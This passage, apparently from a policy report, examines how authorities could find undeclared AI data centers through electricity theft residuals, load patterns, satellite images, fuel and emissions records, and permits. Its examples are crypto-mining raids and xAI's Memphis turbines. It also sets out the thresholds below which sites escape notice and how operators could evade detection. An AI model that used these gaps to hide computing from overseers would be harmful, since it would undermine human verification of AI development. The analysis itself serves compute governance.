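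The balance detects only electricity that nobody paid for, so it does not show that utilities can find AI sites this small. If an AI company pays its bill, its consumption appears in both the transformer reading and the customers' total, leaving no residual. A utility can find a paying AI site only by the size and pattern of its load, which is much harder.

Malaysia's smart meters have also revealed more theft each year. The energy minister, Fadillah Yusof, told Parliament that cases rose from 379 in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025, and he attributed the increase to better detection (Malay Mail, 2026). Most of the 5,133 cases over those five years probably did not involve large mining sites, because losses averaged only about 8,000 ringgit per case.

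### False leads in the Malaysian search

Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids between 2022 and May 2026, according to *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026). The totals given to Parliament don't include the number of inspections that found nothing, so an inspector can't use them to work out how reliable the electricity data is. The average of 25 machines per raid could mean that nearly every raid found machines, or that a few large sites made up for many raids that found none.

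Officials who find an undeclared site can also blame the wrong person for it. Fadillah said that some landlords keep the electricity account in their own name and become liable for hundreds of thousands of ringgit after a tenant mines Bitcoin illegally. Yahya (2026), in *Pemilik rumah sewa jadi mangsa pelombongan Bitcoin berdepan tuntutan TNB*, reported on landlords facing such claims. The same could happen with AI sites in rented buildings.

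### Searches in Iran and Thailand

Iran's state power company, Tavanir, found 19,500 unauthorized cryptocurrency mining machines in one year and more than 22,000 in part of the next, according to the newspaper Kayhan. Kayhan also reported that electricity use between 1 and 6 a.m. had grown by more than 10 percent, and that officials attributed much of this growth to hidden mining. Night-time use is a reasonable clue because mining machines keep running when homes and offices need less power. But hot nights or late factory shifts could also raise it, and a national figure doesn't show where the machines are.

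Iranian officials believe they have found only a small share of illegal mining. Tavanir estimated its load at over 2,000 MW. MEXC's *Iran Menyiapkan Rencana Penindakan Baru yang Menargetkan Penambangan Kripto Ilegal* reports that the head of Tehran province's electricity distributor put the number of active machines at 427,000, over 95 percent of them unlicensed, and the load at more than 1,400 MW. His staff had found 104 sites in the province, with 1,465 machines drawing 3,359 kW, or about 32 kW per site.

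The 41,500 machines that Tavanir found over the two years would have drawn between 95 and 140 MW, or 5 to 10 percent of the estimated load, depending on the estimate. Inspectors may have missed most of the machines, or the estimates may be too high, since officials who have to explain power cuts have some reason to blame illegal miners.

Iran also relies on tips from the public. Tavanir raised its maximum reward from 200 to 300 million tomans, and officials were still offering rewards in June 2026, according to *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* (Combs, 2026). Tehran's utility stressed both smart monitoring and citizens' reports when it announced the seizure of 110 machines from a single commercial unit, according to the news agency ILNA. It didn't specify which had led to the site. In December 2026, amid power shortages, Iran's parliament amended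 the law to make mining without a permit illegal, the Russian news agency Prime reported.

Thai officials started with abnormal electricity use in selected areas. In June 2026, they announced they had searched 14 sites in five provinces and seized 315 machines, according to MGR Online's *มหาดไทย–PEA เดินหน้าปราบปรามเหมืองบิตคอยน์เถื่อน* (2026). They found altered meters and unmetered connections, so this too was a search for stolen electricity.

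### What size of site stands out

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how the search gets harder as sites get smaller. They work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that studies threats to humanity, and assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent:

| H100-equivalents | Constant load | Data centers worldwide above this size | Other customers with similar loads |
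|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals and universities |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size commercial customers |

A utility can easily see a 10 MW load, but it can't tell from the load's size whether the customer trains AI models, mines Bitcoin or makes paper. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a 100 kW load blends in with those of mid-size commercial customers, of which the US has millions.

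This argument rests on a count of customers that might look similar, not on a test in which an analyst searched real utility records for a few hidden AI sites. The comparison with millions of customers also overstates the difficulty of finding hidden sites. If two million customers each drew a constant 100 kW, they would together draw 200,000 MW, almost half of average US demand. Most commercial customers must therefore use less or have a load that rises and falls during the day, and hourly data could rule many of them out.

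Even so, a good test could produce many false leads. Suppose a region has 100,000 customers with a steady load near 100 kW, and ten of them are undeclared AI sites. A test that catches nearly all the AI sites and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others would produce about 1,000 false leads and ten real ones. If the region has 1,000 customers with a steady load near 10 MW, and ten of those are undeclared AI sites, the same test would produce only about ten false leads, and inspectors could visit all of the about 20 flagged sites.

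Satellite images can help identify the larger sites. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs as much cooling equipment as a much larger building normally has. A constant 10 MW load at a small building with that much cooling equipment is therefore stronger evidence of a data center than the load alone. At 1 MW, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel.

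The 10 MW threshold comes partly from a test of software that detects data centers in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed four smaller ones of 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. Four missed sites are too few to establish where detection starts to fail.

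The thresholds also depend on which chips a site uses. With Rubin chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents need only about 2.8 MW, well below the size of site the software found reliably.

Chip sales provide a separate limit on hidden computing. Of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted, it could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million untraced. This is a very loose limit on the largest hidden site, since a million H100s would need about 1,500 MW at full power.

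All these thresholds apply only if the operator isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the operator actively avoids detection, though they expect sites at the upper end to be difficult to conceal. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence against a hidden site, especially one run by a government.

### When a site generates its own power

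A site with its own generators can use far more power than its utility bill shows. Koopmanschap and Barten see this as a weakness of power monitoring at any scale. But most generators burn fuel, so an inspector can still use fuel records and the carbon equation.

Suppose a data center runs 400 MW of gas turbines at full output, and they need 10 GJ of gas, measured as net heat, for each megawatt-hour of electricity:

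| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per day | 400 MW × 24 hours | 9,600 MWh |
| Gas burned per day | 9,600 MWh × 10 GJ/MWh | 96,000 GJ |
| Carbon dioxide per day | 96,000 GJ × 0.0561 t/GJ | About 5,400 t |

The same calculation can also estimate power output from gas deliveries. If the pipeline company delivered 96,000 GJ a day and the site didn't store or resell the gas, turbines that need 10 GJ per megawatt-hour can't have averaged much more than 400 MW. Older turbines that need 12 GJ would produce 333 MW, while an efficient plant that also uses the exhaust heat might need 6.5 GJ and produce 615 MW. Knowing the turbine models would narrow this range.

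If the gas bill lists gross heat, the same gas appears as about 107,000 GJ a day. An inspector who treated that figure as net heat would estimate 444 MW instead of 400 MW.

Fuel use at this scale is hard to overlook. If the site ran on diesel instead, it would need about 2,200 t a day, or some 90 tanker trucks carrying 25 t each. Smaller sites leave much less of a record:

| Constant load | H100s at full power | Gas per day | Carbon dioxide per year |
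|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 261,000 | 96,000 GJ | 1.97 million t |
| 10 MW | 6,500 | 2,400 GJ | 49,000 t |
| 1 MW | 650 | 240 GJ | 4,900 t |
| 100 kW | 65 | 24 GJ | 490 t |

The US reporting threshold for large emitters, 25,000 t a year, is about what a gas plant emits when running constantly at 5 MW. A 10 MW site with its own turbines would therefore have to report its emissions, but a 1 MW site wouldn't. The 400 MW site would also appear in a local gas distributor's report on its large customers, unless it bought its gas from an interstate pipeline. EPA's proposed repeal would end both kinds of report.

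An air permit typically lists a site's turbines and caps their emissions or fuel use, so an inspector can calculate the most power the site may legally generate. Like a grid connection agreement, a permit can exist before the site uses any power, but an operator that ignores the permit can generate more than it allows.

Some on-site power doesn't come from burning fuel. EIA describes a Pennsylvania cryptocurrency mining site that gets electricity directly from a nuclear plant next door. In such cases, an inspector can compare the plant's output with what it uses itself and what it sends to the grid. If the plant generates 1,000 MW, uses 50 MW to run its own equipment and delivers 800 MW to the grid, the other 150 MW must go somewhere else.

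EIA has seen this kind of change in the records of five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania. Generation rose sharply from 2021, when cryptocurrency miners moved in, and the plants used a growing share of it on site. EIA already knew about the miners from press articles and company reports, and the records confirmed those accounts. Such records would be a sensible place to look for other miners.

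### What the records showed about xAI's turbines

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used gas turbines at its Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, before the site had its full grid connection. The available records gave very different impressions of how much power it had:

| Record | Power | H100s it could supply at full power |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | 150 MW | 98,000 |
| Air permit application for 15 turbines | 247 MW | 161,000 |
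| Overflight that showed 35 turbines | About 420 MW | 275,000 |

The grid figure comes from ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*. An inspector who looked only at the grid connection would have missed the turbines. xAI's January 2025 permit application showed that the company wanted turbines but covered fewer than half of those on the site.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, commissioned the March 2025 flight that found all 35 turbines. Thermal images from a second flight in April showed that at least 33 were hot. The images were good evidence that most of the turbines were running, but they couldn't show how much power the turbines were producing, so 420 MW is an upper limit on their output. An inspector shouldn't automatically add the grid's 150 MW to that figure, because xAI used the turbines partly to make up for grid power it didn't have yet.

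ARI refers to 20 unpermitted turbines and "double their permitted capacity", probably meaning the 20 turbines that the application left out. None of the 35 turbines had an air permit at the time of the flight. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment, and environmental groups disputed that exemption. In July 2025, the county health department granted a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 MW, valid until January 2027. Inspectors could check later operation against the permit's legal limit, but they couldn't use it to determine how much power the site had used before.

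ARI also cites a satellite analysis that found a 79 percent rise in peak pollution near the site. The rise supports the claim that the turbines were running, but it is a poor basis for estimating their power, because turbines of the same size can emit very different amounts of pollution.

Gas delivery records would have been more useful. At 10 GJ per megawatt-hour, 35 turbines at full output would burn about 101,000 GJ a day, compared with 59,000 GJ for the 15 in the application. Daily readings from the gas company's meter would have shown whether the site was burning more than those 15 turbines could use, without a flyover.
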